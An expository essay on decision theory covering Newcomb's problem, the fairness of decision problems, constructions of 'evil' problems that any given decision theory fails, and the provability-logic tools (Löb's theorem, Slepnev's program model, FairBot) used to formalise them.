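# "Evil" decision problems in provability logic, and whether counterfactual-based decision theories handle them sensibly

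## Predictors that reward irrational choices, and what makes a test fair

A decision theory is a rule that takes a description of a problem and returns an action. A decision problem specifies the outcome for any agent placed in it. A natural way to compare two decision theories is to put a follower of each into the same problem and see who ends up richer. "Evil" decision problems complicate this comparison. For any decision theory, one can construct a problem that rewards agents only for what they choose, yet on which the theory does worse than some trivial rule, such as always taking the first option listed. drnickbone, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, gave the argument in words, and Benja Fallenstein turned it into a theorem of provability logic, which studies what a formal system such as arithmetic can prove about its own proofs.

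Losing on such a problem counts against a theory only if the problem is a fair test. Philosophers were arguing about what makes a test fair long before the theorem. The debate goes back to a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Earlier, a very reliable predictor forecast the choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in the box. The agent knows all this and wants only money.

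Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses an act based on what it causes. Let p be the agent's probability that box B is full. The act has no effect on p, so one-boxing is worth $1,000,000p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* illustrates this with a friend who watched the predictor fill the boxes and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether box B is empty or full, so you know her advice in advance.

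Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats an act as evidence about its outcome, so it weights each outcome by its probability given the act. If the agent trusts the predictor to be right 95% of the time, one-boxing has an expected value of 0.95 × 1,000,000 = 950,000 and two-boxing has an expected value of 0.05 × 1,001,000 + 0.95 × 1,000 = 51,000, so EDT takes one box.

If that were the only puzzle, EDT would look like the theory to follow to make money, but it does badly in the smoking lesion problem. In this problem, a lesion makes people love smoking and also, separately, gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless and pleasant. CDT recommends smoking. EDT recommends abstaining because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining doesn't prevent cancer.

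*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the smoking lesion problem. Functional decision theory (FDT) treats the agent's decision procedure as a mathematical function and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. The predictor in Newcomb's problem uses an accurate model of the agent, so the model and the agent are like two calculators given the same sum, and an FDT agent never imagines them giving different answers. If her function returns "one box", box B is very probably full, and if it returns "two boxes", box B is very probably empty, so she takes one box. The lesion contains no model of her, so she treats her chance of cancer as the same whether or not she smokes, and she smokes.

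Updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, belongs to the same family. A UDT agent picks the policy, or map from possible observations to actions, that looks best before it has observed anything. In Newcomb's problem the agent learns nothing before choosing that would make the two theories disagree, so UDT also one-boxes.

### "Why ain't you rich?"

One-boxers mostly leave with a million and two-boxers mostly with a thousand, so one-boxers taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?" Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, answer that if someone predicts behaviour well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". David Lewis gives the same answer on behalf of two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He writes that the riches "were reserved for the irrational",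 and argues that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because there was no million to be had by the time they chose.

This argument rests on the claim that one-boxers and two-boxers have different options. A one-boxer who finds the million in effect chose it over $1,001,000, while a two-boxer who finds box B empty chose $1,000 over nothing. Schwarz's chapter compares one-boxers to business-class passengers, who are richer than people in economy, but not because they fly business class. James Joyce, another defender of CDT, lets his two-boxer admit that she wishes she were the type who refuses the $1,000. He says she envies the one-boxer's options, which she can do without admiring the one-boxer's choice.

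Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, a forerunner of the work on FDT, replies that the predictor rewards agents she predicts will take only box B, whatever their reasons. An agent who takes only box B because of EDT gets the million, and so does one who takes it because "B" is painted in a nicer colour. As Yudkowsky and Soares put it, "Newcomb's predictor doesn't punish rational agents; she punishes two-boxers." To get the million, a causal theorist need only be someone who predictably gives up the $1,000 in the other box.

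Yudkowsky uses a case from Derek Parfit to answer the objection that it is odd to reward people for predicted choices, since people make decisions for their effects and not to be predicted. A driver finds a man stranded in the desert. Rescuing him would cost her $20 in food and petrol, and she will do it only if she expects him to pay her $100 once they reach town. He cannot lie convincingly, so if he is the kind of man who would see no further point in paying once he was safe at home, she drives on. His future choice matters to her because it determines whether she gets her $100, not because she has a grudge against rational people.

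The taunt can also be tested on a version of the puzzle in which the agent sees the money first. In Gibbard and Harper's version, a million people open box B before deciding whether to take the visible thousand. Ten thousand of them find a million dollars, and only a hundred of those take the extra thousand. Under both CDT and EDT, one should take it, since the million is already in hand. Applied consistently, the taunt implies that one should leave it, because people disposed to leave it are the ones who become millionaires. Gibbard and Harper think this is absurd and conclude that something is wrong with the taunt. Yudkowsky accepts that one should leave the thousand, arguing that this looks foolish only according to the theory being examined and that the agents who do it are rich.

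Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post that grew out of his referee report on Yudkowsky and Soares's paper, doubts that being richer settles which theory is right. He points out that "doing better" has at least two meanings. An agent who can see what is in the box gets $1,000 more by following CDT than by following FDT, whether the box holds the million or is empty. FDT comes out ahead only if one also counts that FDT agents tend to meet fuller boxes. Schwarz thinks this second way of counting makes sense for an engineer deciding which rule to build into an agent that will live a long time among predictors. Even the engineer's answer depends on the surroundings, though, because somebody might be out to punish FDT agents in particular. Schwarz also distinguishes the question of which rule is best to install from the question of what to do when the money is in plain sight.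 He concedes that he cannot prove his verdict from premises that both sides accept. Lewis had already called the dispute a standoff, and *Richness and rationality*, a later paper on the taunt, also argues that the taunt does not resolve the debate over CDT.

Schwarz is right that we need a further premise to get from "agents with this rule end up richer" to "this choice is rational". Even if we grant that premise and measure theories by what their followers earn, we still have to decide which problems belong in the test. The objection that a problem rewards irrationality covers several different complaints.

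### Three ways to reward a disposition

In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote before the 2010 paper, the two-boxer protests that it isn't his fault if the predictor rewards only "people with irrational dispositions". A problem-setter could reward such dispositions in at least three ways.

A predictor could base its reward on the decision theory an agent follows. Yudkowsky imagines one who hates agents that follow some theory Q. She inspects each agent at seven in the morning, leaves box B empty if the agent follows Q, and fills it for everyone else. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* describes a demon who scans your brain and tortures you if you are rational enough. In both cases, what the agent does afterwards doesn't affect how the predictor or demon treats it.

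She could pay for a prediction of the agent's own choice, as in Newcomb's problem.

Or she could reward agents for acting differently from a fixed program, F, written before any agent arrives. She runs F on the problem, then pays $1,000,000 to any agent who chooses a different action from F's and nothing to agents who choose the same one. She doesn't need to predict the agent's choice because she can wait to observe it.

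All three arrangements in the table use Newcomb's two actions, and F takes both boxes by assumption. A follower of Q may never make one of the two choices, but the payoff rule still covers it.

| What the payment depends on | Q-agent takes only B | Other agent takes only B | Q-agent takes both | Other agent takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theory: box B is empty for Q-agents, full for others | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |
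| The predicted choice: Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Difference from F, which takes both | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |

In the top row, two agents who take the same action get payoffs that differ by a million dollars. A Q-agent can get at most $1,000. In the other two rows, the payoff depends only on the agent's action.

Newcomb's problem meets this requirement only if the predictor is perfect. If she sometimes errs, two one-boxers can get different sums, though they still face the same odds as long as she predicts every kind of agent equally well. In Nozick's own version, one-boxers did not all face the same odds. In a footnote, he had the predictor leave box B empty for anyone she expected to decide by tossing a coin, so a one-boxer who tossed a coin did worse than one who thought it over.

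### Two definitions of a fair problem

Yudkowsky calls a fair problem "decision-determined", meaning that "all agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff", whichever algorithm produced the decision. Because equal payoffs can arise by luck, he also requires that no step in the mechanism that computes the outcome refer to any property of the agent except what the agent chooses, or would choose, at a decision the agent really does face in that problem. Suppose everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who took vaccine B was ill for a month. Suppose also that there are two genotypes, and that B would have made people with the second genotype ill for only a day, but by coincidence none of them ever took it. Everyone who took the same vaccine had the same outcome, but the problem fails the stricter requirement because B's effect depends on genotype.

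This rules out problems that pay people for the decision theory they use, or for their genes, names or age. A fair problem can still involve chance, provided the odds are the same for everyone who makes the same choice. The last clause also rules out a mind reader who pays people for what they would do in another problem they will never face.

Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a problem as fair if the agent believes nothing false about it and "the outcome depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". This definition excludes much the same cases, including the mind reader. The condition on beliefs also excludes cases where an agent does badly because somebody has misinformed her. The 2010 paper handles these separately, by assuming full knowledge of the mechanism when it compares agents.

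Schwarz objects that the dispute is over what "depends only on" means. A causal theorist says that the outcome of Newcomb's problem depends on the agent's behavior and also on what is in box B, which is outside her control, so the problem isn't fair. An evidential theorist reads "depends" as a matter of evidence, and on that reading EDT often beats FDT. Schwarz sees no independent standard by which FDT wins across the fair problems. Yudkowsky had already described a narrower class of problems that suits the causal theorist. In an "action-determined" problem, the mechanism may refer only to acts the agent has already performed, not to acts that someone expects of her. He holds that no agent can outperform a CDT agent on such problems.

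A problem that pays agents for choosing differently from F passes even this narrower test of fairness, because the problem-setter considers only the agent's action, and only after the agent has acted. The two-boxer's complaint about unequal options doesn't apply either. In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers and two-boxers are offered different sums, but here F returns the same answer no matter who is playing, so everyone has the same options.

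### Could one theory be best on every fair problem?

Yudkowsky describes an agent, Gloria, who is told the mechanism of a decision-determined problem, works out the payoff each decision gives any agent who makes it, and makes the decision with the highest payoff. No agent can do better on such a problem, because everyone faces the same payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares more cautiously say that no theory wins on every problem, but that one may match or beat all its rivals on the fair ones, if someone can make "fair" precise. They had not managed to construct an "intuitively fair" problem on which FDT loses to a rival.

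The definition needs the word "intuitively" because, read literally, it counts as fair a game that they judge unfair to Fiona, their FDT agent. In a footnote, they consider keeping a copy of Fiona and punishing anyone who acts as the copy does. This game rewards differing from F, with Fiona's own procedure as F, so she always loses, while followers of CDT or EDT might win. It still meets the letter of the definition, since the outcome depends only on what the agent does. They suggest comparing Fiona's score with what a CDT agent gets in the matching game of "act differently from the CDT agent", but add that they don't know a general way to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into its counterpart for another.

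In 1981, Lewis considered a similar problem in which Newcomb's predictor announces that she will leave the million for whichever choice is irrational under EDT. Suppose one-boxing is irrational under EDT. Then the million is there for predicted one-boxers, so one-boxing is excellent evidence of a million, and EDT recommends it. If two-boxing is irrational under EDT, EDT recommends two-boxing by the same reasoning. If neither is irrational, she leaves nothing, and taking both boxes is better by $1,000, which makes one-boxing irrational. Every case leads to a contradiction, so Lewis concluded that the problem is impossible and that nobody can openly reward choices that are irrational under EDT.

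Lewis considered the objection that an agent already certain of two-boxing gives one-boxing probability zero, so she has no probabilities conditional on one-boxing and the contradiction does not go through. He answered that someone so certain is no longer deliberating. That may be enough for a standard of rationality, which need not give an answer when the question is badly posed. But a decision theory, in the sense of a rule that returns an action for every problem it is given, must return something, and a problem-setter can run it to see what it returns. Gloria's perfect record also depends on the assumption that she knows the payoff of each decision, and it is not obvious that she can know this when the payoffs are defined from her own choice. This leaves open whether any one decision theory can be best on every fair problem.

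## Building a fair problem that a chosen theory must fail

In 2012 drnickbone described two problems that suggest every decision theory must fail some fair problem. His post, *Problematic Problems for TDT*, addressed only timeless decision theory (TDT), from Yudkowsky's 2010 paper. Like an FDT agent, a TDT agent treats its own choice and the choice of an accurate simulation of itself as a single choice, and both problems depend on this.

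### Two problems for timeless decision theory

In Problem 1, a predictor known to be truthful presents the usual two boxes, with $1,000 in box A. She announces that before the agent came in, she simulated a TDT agent facing this same problem. She put $1,000,000 in box B if the simulated agent took only that box, and left it empty if the simulated agent took both. She doesn't reveal what the simulated agent chose.

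A TDT agent leaves with $1,000 if it takes both boxes, because the simulated agent did the same, and with $1,000,000 if it takes only box B. So it takes only box B, and box B is full. A CDT agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000. An EDT agent also takes both, because it can work out that the simulated agent took one box, and its own choice gives it no further evidence about what that agent did. The difference is only $1,000, but if the predictor put almost $1,000,000 in box A, the CDT agent would get nearly twice as much as the TDT agent.

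In Problem 2, one of ten numbered boxes contains $1,000,000, and an agent who takes more than one box gets nothing. The predictor has run many simulations of a TDT agent on this problem and put the money in the box the agent was least likely to take. If several boxes tied, she used the one with the lowest number. A TDT agent has at most a 10% chance of winning, which it achieves by choosing each box with equal probability. All ten boxes then tie, so the money is in box 1. A CDT agent who follows this reasoning takes box 1 and is certain to win. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent's chance would be 1%.

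drnickbone contrasts these with a plainly unfair problem, "Discrimination", which is Yudkowsky's example of theory Q with TDT as Q. In Problems 1 and 2 the predictor doesn't examine the agent at all. She fills the boxes before anyone arrives, their contents are the same for every visitor, and any two visitors who take the same boxes leave with the same money.

### The general recipe

Problem 1 doesn't defeat every theory. Suppose the predictor simulates a CDT agent instead. It takes both boxes, so box B is empty, and nobody can get more than the $1,000 that a CDT agent gets. Problem 2 is more general. A commenter on the post pointed out that it works with any decision theory in TDT's place, and suggested that this might rule out a best decision theory altogether. If the victim theory always returns a definite option, a simpler construction is enough:

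1. Choose a victim theory.
2. Describe a problem with at least two options, in which the payoffs depend on what the victim theory returns when given this same description.
3. Run the victim theory on the description and note the option it returns.
4. Pay a large prize to any agent who takes a different option, and a small one to any agent who takes the same option.

This is the game of differing from a fixed program F, with the theory under test as F.

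The description in step 2 can refer to itself without being circular because it contains the victim's program, not the victim's answer, so the problem-setter can finish writing it before she runs anything. The victim takes the finished text as input and returns an option, and the problem-setter then sets the payoffs. The victim has to reason about the description without executing it. If it tried to find the payoffs by running the predictor's simulation itself, the simulated victim would start another simulation, and so on forever.

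Lewis derived a contradiction from a similar game because he assumed that EDT would recommend whichever option the predictor had rewarded. The recipe assumes only that the chosen theory returns some option, which can be the worse one without contradiction. Fallenstein's version in provability logic proves that such a self-referring problem exists, which a description in English does not.

Once the victim's answer is fixed, a simple rule can beat it. If the victim returns option 1, an agent that always takes option 2 gets the large prize, without needing to know which theory is the victim or why option 2 has the larger prize. This rule does terribly on most other problems, so its success here is no reason to adopt it. But that success shows that the victim isn't the best theory on every fair problem.

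Adding the right answer for this one problem to the victim theory doesn't solve the general difficulty, because the amended theory has an evil problem of its own. Another commenter compared this to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If we add an unprovable sentence to the axioms of arithmetic, the new system has a new unprovable sentence. The same commenter noted, however, that an agent with a device that could tell whether any given program ever halts might always win fair problems if the predictor had no such device and therefore couldn't simulate the agent.

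This method works only because the predictor targets one theory chosen in advance. A commenter named Nesov described a game in which the predictor instead simulates whoever is playing and puts $100 in the box that the simulated player didn't choose. If players can't make themselves unpredictable, nobody wins this game, so no theory does better on it than any other.

### Is the simulated agent the same as the chooser?

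One objection to Problem 1 is that TDT agents and other agents don't face the same problem. A CDT agent knows that it isn't the simulated agent, but a TDT agent doesn't know this about itself, because of the theory it runs rather than any choice it makes. To illustrate this, a commenter imagined "TDT-prime", which is identical to TDT except for some irrelevant detail that distinguishes it from the simulated agent. TDT-prime could take both boxes and get $1,001,000.

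Another commenter developed this idea with two TDT agents, Alice and Bob, whose programs differ only in a comment giving the agent's name. The predictor simulates Alice and reveals the code it simulated. Alice finds an exact match with her own code, so she takes one box. Bob finds a difference, concludes that he isn't the simulated agent, and takes both.

drnickbone worried that agents who distinguish themselves from near-copies in this way would also stop cooperating with them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each do better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays. Two TDT agents can cooperate because each sees that the other will choose as it does. The commenter replied that Alice and Bob could still cooperate, because each would see an opponent whose code is the same as its own except for the name. In Problem 1 their positions differ,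 because the simulated agent has Alice's code and not Bob's. This seems a good answer to the worry about cooperation, but it doesn't help Alice, who still gets less than Bob on the problem built from her own program.

drnickbone took up these ideas in a follow-up post of May 2012, *Sneaky Strategies for TDT*. One tactic is for a TDT agent to take both boxes if it can prove that it isn't the simulated agent, and one box otherwise. For this to work reliably, the agent has to compare its full computational state with the simulated agent's, including its beliefs and the theorems it has proved. The predictor can defeat the tactic by choosing the simulated agent at random from all possible TDT programs and not revealing which one she chose. No TDT agent can then prove that it wasn't the one simulated, so they all take one box, and CDT agents get $1,000 more.

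She can also draw the simulated agent from a mixed population. Suppose it runs TDT with probability p, and otherwise runs something whose choice is unconnected to the visitor's. A TDT visitor who takes only box B gives up $1,000 but raises the chance that the box is full by p, which is worth p × $1,000,000. It should therefore take one box whenever p is greater than 1/1,000. A CDT visitor takes both boxes and again expects $1,000 more than the TDT visitor.

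A commenter simplified this so that the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a TDT agent or a CDT agent. Even so, a TDT visitor expects $500,000 and a CDT visitor expects $501,000. If TDT agents took both boxes too, everyone would get $1,000. Someone else objected that CDT hasn't outperformed TDT in any sense that matters, because CDT agents make box B less likely to be full by taking both boxes. That loses both kinds of agent half a million dollars in expectation, and CDT agents merely lose slightly less from their own mistake.

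drnickbone also considers a TDT agent that refuses to let any rival beat it, in the hope that TDT agents will eventually outnumber the others. In Problem 1 it would take both boxes. The simulated agent would do the same, so box B would be empty and everyone would leave with $1,000. The TDT agent would be giving up $999,000 to stop CDT agents from getting $1,000 more than it does. drnickbone didn't know what to make of this.

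### Are the problems unfair after all?

Commenters also suggested that the problems are unfair in some way that Yudkowsky's definition misses. One proposed that any problem in which the predictor simulates a particular decision theory should count as unfair. But the same commenter noted that we can't always tell whether a computation simulates a given theory, because the theory's name needn't appear in it.

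drnickbone's later variants illustrate the difficulty. In one of them, the predictor forecasts which agents will exist in the future, simulates a representative sample of them on the ten-box problem, and puts the money in the box they are least likely to take. The rules don't mention TDT. But if most future agents run TDT, it does as badly as it did in Problem 2. drnickbone also points out that anyone who complains that these problems reward irrationality is repeating what defenders of CDT say about Newcomb's problem.

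Another commenter doubted that any revised definition of fairness would succeed. They compared excluding these problems to claiming that arithmetic is complete "except for things that are like Godel sentences", when nobody has defined "like".

Others replied that such problems can't help us rank theories if every theory fails its own version. This is reasonable as advice about ranking, and it fits Yudkowsky and Soares's suggestion to compare how each theory does on the game built against it. But people who give this reply accept that every theory loses to some rival on some problem that meets the definition of fairness.

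### Could the victim choose at random?

The recipe assumes that the victim always gives the same answer. Suppose there are two options and the victim chooses by tossing a coin. The predictor runs the victim once and rewards the option it didn't take. When a follower of the theory then faces the problem, its toss is independent of the earlier one, so it wins half the time. No other agent can do better, because none knows how the first toss came out.

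The computer scientist Paul Christiano commented on Fallenstein's formal version that the problem goes away if an agent randomises and its environment can't observe the randomness, and that an optimal decision theory still seems at least a bit plausible. The reply was that drnickbone had already covered this case with Problem 2. The predictor can offer three or more options and reward the one the victim is least likely to take, using a fixed rule to break ties.

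The victim's probabilities of taking each of the ten boxes add up to 1, so the smallest is at most 1/10. The prize is in a box with the smallest probability, so that probability is also the victim's chance of winning. A victim that always takes box 3 leaves the other nine tied at zero, so the prize goes into box 1 and the victim never wins. A victim that takes box 7 with probability 9%, and every other box with a higher probability, wins 9% of the time. Only a victim that chooses uniformly reaches 10%. All ten boxes then tie, so the prize goes into box 1, and a different agent that always takes box 1 always wins.

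The reply to Christiano claimed that no theory can put any probability on the rewarded option. This is slightly too strong, since the uniform chooser gives it 1/10. The construction also works with only two options. A uniform chooser then wins half the time, while an agent that always takes the first option always wins. Adding options only lowers the targeted theory's chance of winning.

The predictor has to know the victim's exact probabilities, including when they are equal, but she doesn't have to foresee individual coin tosses. A commenter pointed out that she can't learn from a sample that the probabilities are exactly equal. If she runs a uniform chooser many times, some box will come up least often by chance. If she puts the prize there, it is equally likely to be in any of the ten boxes, and no visitor has more than a 10% chance of finding it.

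drnickbone suggested that she could instead prove the probabilities equal by checking where the program calls for random bits. He conceded that this might be difficult, because a program can ask for more random bits depending on the ones it has already received, and the tree of possible outcomes may have no limit. She could then fall back on a statistical test, and treat the boxes as tied if a billion runs showed no significant difference. This might let a TDT agent win slightly more than 10% of the time, since it could favour box 1 by an amount too small for the test to detect.

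Christiano is right when the environment has access only to samples of the agent's behaviour, but the reply to him is right when it has access to the agent's exact probabilities. He also objected that a rival that works out the victim's answer wins only because it has more time to think.

### Tactics for the ten boxes

A TDT agent can sometimes do better than choosing uniformly. drnickbone imagines that each agent derives a favourite number, 1 or 2, from its source code and always takes that box. If the simulated agent's favourite is 1, the other nine boxes tie at zero probability of being chosen, and the prize goes into box 2. If its favourite is 2, the prize goes into box 1. A visitor who doesn't know which TDT agent the predictor simulated therefore has a 50% chance of winning, as does a CDT agent.

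This tactic fails if the predictor simulates many different TDT agents and puts the prize in the box that they are collectively least likely to take. If half of them take box 1 and half take box 2, the prize goes into box 3. The tactic also fails if the predictor shows the simulated agent's code to both the visitor and the simulated agent. An agent that recognises the code as its own can then do no better than choose uniformly.

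In a discussion below the post, drnickbone and a commenter worked out tactics for versions in which the predictor shows the simulated agent some other agent's code. Each TDT agent derives an "unlucky" number from 1 to 10 from its own code and takes the box with that number least often. The prize is then in the simulated agent's unlucky box, and a visitor who sees that agent's code can usually take it. The exception is a visitor with the same unlucky number, which is supposed to avoid that box. If the predictor averages over many simulations, this visitor can still take the box, because it avoids that box in all the other cases. If the predictor reads the probabilities from a single case, the visitor has to choose almost uniformly, and its overall chance of winning is about 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91.

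| What the predictor does | TDT agent's tactic | TDT agent's chance | Best chance for a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulates one TDT agent and keeps its code secret | Favourite number | 50% | 50% |
| Reveals the simulated agent's code, which matches the visitor's | Uniform choice | 10% | 100% |
| Pools many TDT agents | Uniform choice | 10% | 100% |
| Simulates one case, showing the simulated agent another agent's code | Unlucky number | about 91% | 100% |
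| Simulates many cases, showing a different agent's code each time | Unlucky number | nearly 100% | 100% |

drnickbone's last suggestion is aimed at rivals with less computing power. TDT agents could agree to make one box very slightly less likely than the others, and pick that box with a "logical coin", a calculation so long that only they and the predictor can finish it. A CDT agent that simulated ordinary TDT agents would see equal probabilities, take box 1 and probably lose. This could defeat a rival that tries to calculate the answer. But if the prize is in box 7, an agent that always takes box 7 still wins.

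All these tactics work only if the predictor doesn't single out one agent. If she builds the ten-box problem from one complete program, including any tactic it uses, and gives that program its own code, the program can't win more than 10% of the time.

### Skalse's counterexample

*A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (Skalse, 2021) reaches the same conclusion without simulating an agent. A transparent box holds $1,000, and the agent may take either that box or an opaque one, but not both. The opaque box is empty if the theory under test permits taking it. Otherwise it holds $2,000. The agent knows all this.

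If the theory permits only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, and anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If it permits only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, and anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If it permits both, the opaque box is empty, so a follower who takes it with any positive probability expects less than $1,000, while an agent who is certain to take the transparent box always gets $1,000.

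Randomising doesn't help, because the opaque box is empty if the theory allows even a small chance of taking it. The problem-setter only has to work out what the theory permits, without comparing probabilities or breaking ties, and Skalse argues that this must be possible if anyone can use the theory. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, she can build a version of the problem for those beliefs. If the theory permits either box, an agent following it might happen to take the better one, but the theory doesn't guarantee it. If we amend the theory to require that choice, we can build a new counterexample from the amended theory.

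The argument assumes that a satisfactory theory always permits at least one option. Skalse notes that this excludes ratificationism, the view that an agent should choose only an option that still looks best when she supposes she has chosen it. In some problems, no option passes that test.

drnickbone looked mainly for ways a TDT agent could do better on these problems. Skalse asks instead whether losing on such a problem counts against a theory. He considers the charge of unfairness and finds no obvious principle that would exclude the problem. Somebody can win it, every visitor has the same options, and the problem-setter can prepare the boxes without knowing which theory the visitor follows.

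Skalse takes more seriously the idea, also suggested earlier by commenters on drnickbone's post, that agents with different theories don't face the same problem. He distinguishes three ways two situations can be equivalent. They are physically equivalent if the same actions have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents observe the same things, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. A follower of the theory under test and a follower of a rival theory are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if each knows which theory she follows, their beliefs about the boxes given each action differ, so their situations aren't epistemically equivalent. If epistemic equivalence is the kind that matters, the counterexample fails.

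This standard also rules out many comparisons in Newcomb's problem. If a CDT agent and an EDT agent know their own theories, each can predict its own choice and infer what is in the opaque box. They then have different beliefs, so by this standard they aren't facing the same problem. Anyone who uses the standard to defend a theory against the counterexample therefore can't also claim that EDT agents outperform CDT agents in that version of Newcomb's problem.

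Finally, Skalse considers whether the theory might be making the right choice even though a rival gets more. Its followers get $1,000 if it recommends the transparent box, and would get nothing if it recommended the opaque box. This defence is plausible, but the rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 doesn't seem to have made a mistake either, so the rational choice would have to depend on which theory an agent already follows. Skalse doesn't see how to spell this out, and suspects it amounts to saying that the two agents face different problems.

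## Writing agents and problems as formulas of provability logic

The method for building a problem that a given agent must fail uses a description that refers to that agent's own answer. Fallenstein wrote both agents and problems as formulas of provability logic that describe computer programs. A theorem about this logic guarantees that the self-reference has exactly one solution.

### Slepnev's program for Newcomb's problem

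Vladimir Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, turns Newcomb's problem into two programs. One is the agent, which returns either "one box" or "two boxes". The other is the universe, which runs the agent and returns the money the agent receives. With the names changed to match the boxes above, the universe looks like this:

```
Universe():
    forecast = Agent()
    box_B = 1000000 if forecast is "one box", otherwise 0
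    choice = Agent()
    return box_B if choice is "one box", otherwise box_B + 1000
```

The universe runs Agent() twice, once for the predictor's forecast and once for the actual choice. Agent() is deterministic, so both runs return the same answer and the predictor is never wrong.

The agent has the source code of both programs, but it can't run Universe() to find out what each choice pays, because the two programs would call each other forever. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes the same regress between two players who simulate each other. Slepnev's agent instead looks for proofs, which can establish facts about a program without running it. For example, it checks whether there is a proof that if Agent() returns "one box", then Universe() returns 1,000,000.

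If no such proof exists, a search for one never ends. Slepnev therefore gives both programs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether any given program ever stops. A program that searches for a proof of X, and stops when it finds one, halts exactly if X has a proof, so the agent can use the oracle to check whether X is provable. One of drnickbone's commenters had suggested that an agent with such a device might always win if the predictor had none, but here the universe has one too. Nobody can build a halting oracle, but Barasz and colleagues point out that the theorems they rely on also have versions for proofs of limited length, so ordinary programs could behave the same way by searching a very long but finite list of proofs.

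This version of Newcomb's problem is fair in Yudkowsky's sense because the universe uses only what Agent() returns. Slepnev shows from the universe's code alone that an agent gets $1,000,000 if it returns "one box" and $1,000 if it returns "two boxes".

### Peano arithmetic and the box

Slepnev's agent needs a formal system in which to look for proofs. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on). It has axioms for addition, multiplication and induction. Induction is the principle that if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every natural number has it.

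PA can express facts about programs and proofs because we can code both as numbers. Once every sentence and every proof has a number, "PA proves X" becomes "some number codes a proof of the sentence with X's number", which is a sentence of arithmetic. Logicians abbreviate it as □X.

Gödel-Löb provability logic (GL) is ordinary propositional logic with this box added. Its formulas contain ⊤ (true), ⊥ (false), variables, the usual connectives and □. A formula without variables is closed, and it stands for one definite sentence of arithmetic. For example:

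- □⊥ means "PA proves a contradiction".
- ¬□⊥ means "PA is consistent".
- □□⊥ means "PA proves that PA proves a contradiction".

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, GL has two axioms besides the tautologies of propositional logic. One is □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y), so if PA proves an implication and its premise, it also proves the conclusion. The other is □(□X → X) → □X, which expresses Martin Löb's theorem, discussed below. GL also has two rules of inference. One may infer Y from X and X → Y, and one may infer □X once GL has proved X.

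In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that these axioms are enough. GL proves a formula exactly if PA proves every sentence obtained by replacing the formula's variables with sentences of arithmetic. A closed formula has no variables to replace, so GL proves it exactly if PA does. This is useful in practice because a program can always determine whether GL proves a given formula, but no program can determine whether PA proves any given sentence. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) verified Solovay's theorem in the proof assistant Lean 4. They know of no earlier machine-checked proof.

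### Gödel, Löb and fixed points

Fallenstein's construction depends on three theorems about provability.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses its consistency. A contradiction implies everything, so if PA were inconsistent, every search for a proof would succeed. PA can't rule this out, so it can never prove that an agent's search will fail.

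Barasz and colleagues give the example of a program that always defects in the prisoner's dilemma. PA proves that the program defects. It is also true that PA doesn't prove that the program cooperates, but PA can't prove this. It becomes provable if we add the axiom ¬□⊥ to PA, and they call the resulting system PA+1. PA+2 has the stronger axiom ¬□□⊥, which expresses the consistency of PA+1, and so on. These stronger systems will be useful for agents that do badly when they can search for proofs only in PA.

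Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □X → X, then PA proves X. PA therefore proves □X → X only for sentences X that it also proves. This is surprising because □X → X means only that if PA proves X, then X is true, which one might expect PA to prove for every X.

1. Suppose PA proves □X → X. By a lemma of Gödel's, there is a sentence B for which PA proves B ↔ (□B → X).
2. PA can therefore prove that if □B holds, then □(□B → X) holds, and hence □□B → □X.
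3. PA also proves □B → □□B. Combining this with step 2 gives □B → □X.
4. Since we supposed that PA proves □X → X, PA proves □B → X.
5. By step 1, □B → X is equivalent to B, so PA proves B. It follows that PA proves □B, and then step 4 gives X.

Gödel's second theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which X is ⊥. The formula □⊥ → ⊥ is another way of writing ¬□⊥, so if PA proved its own consistency, it would also prove ⊥.

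Löb's theorem applies when proving that an agent will do something would make the agent do it. Barasz and colleagues describe a program, FairBot, that cooperates with an opponent exactly if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. Suppose FairBot plays a copy of itself, and let C be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with its copy". PA can prove □C → C from FairBot's code, so by Löb's theorem PA proves C, and both copies cooperate. Without the theorem, mutual defection would seem just as consistent.

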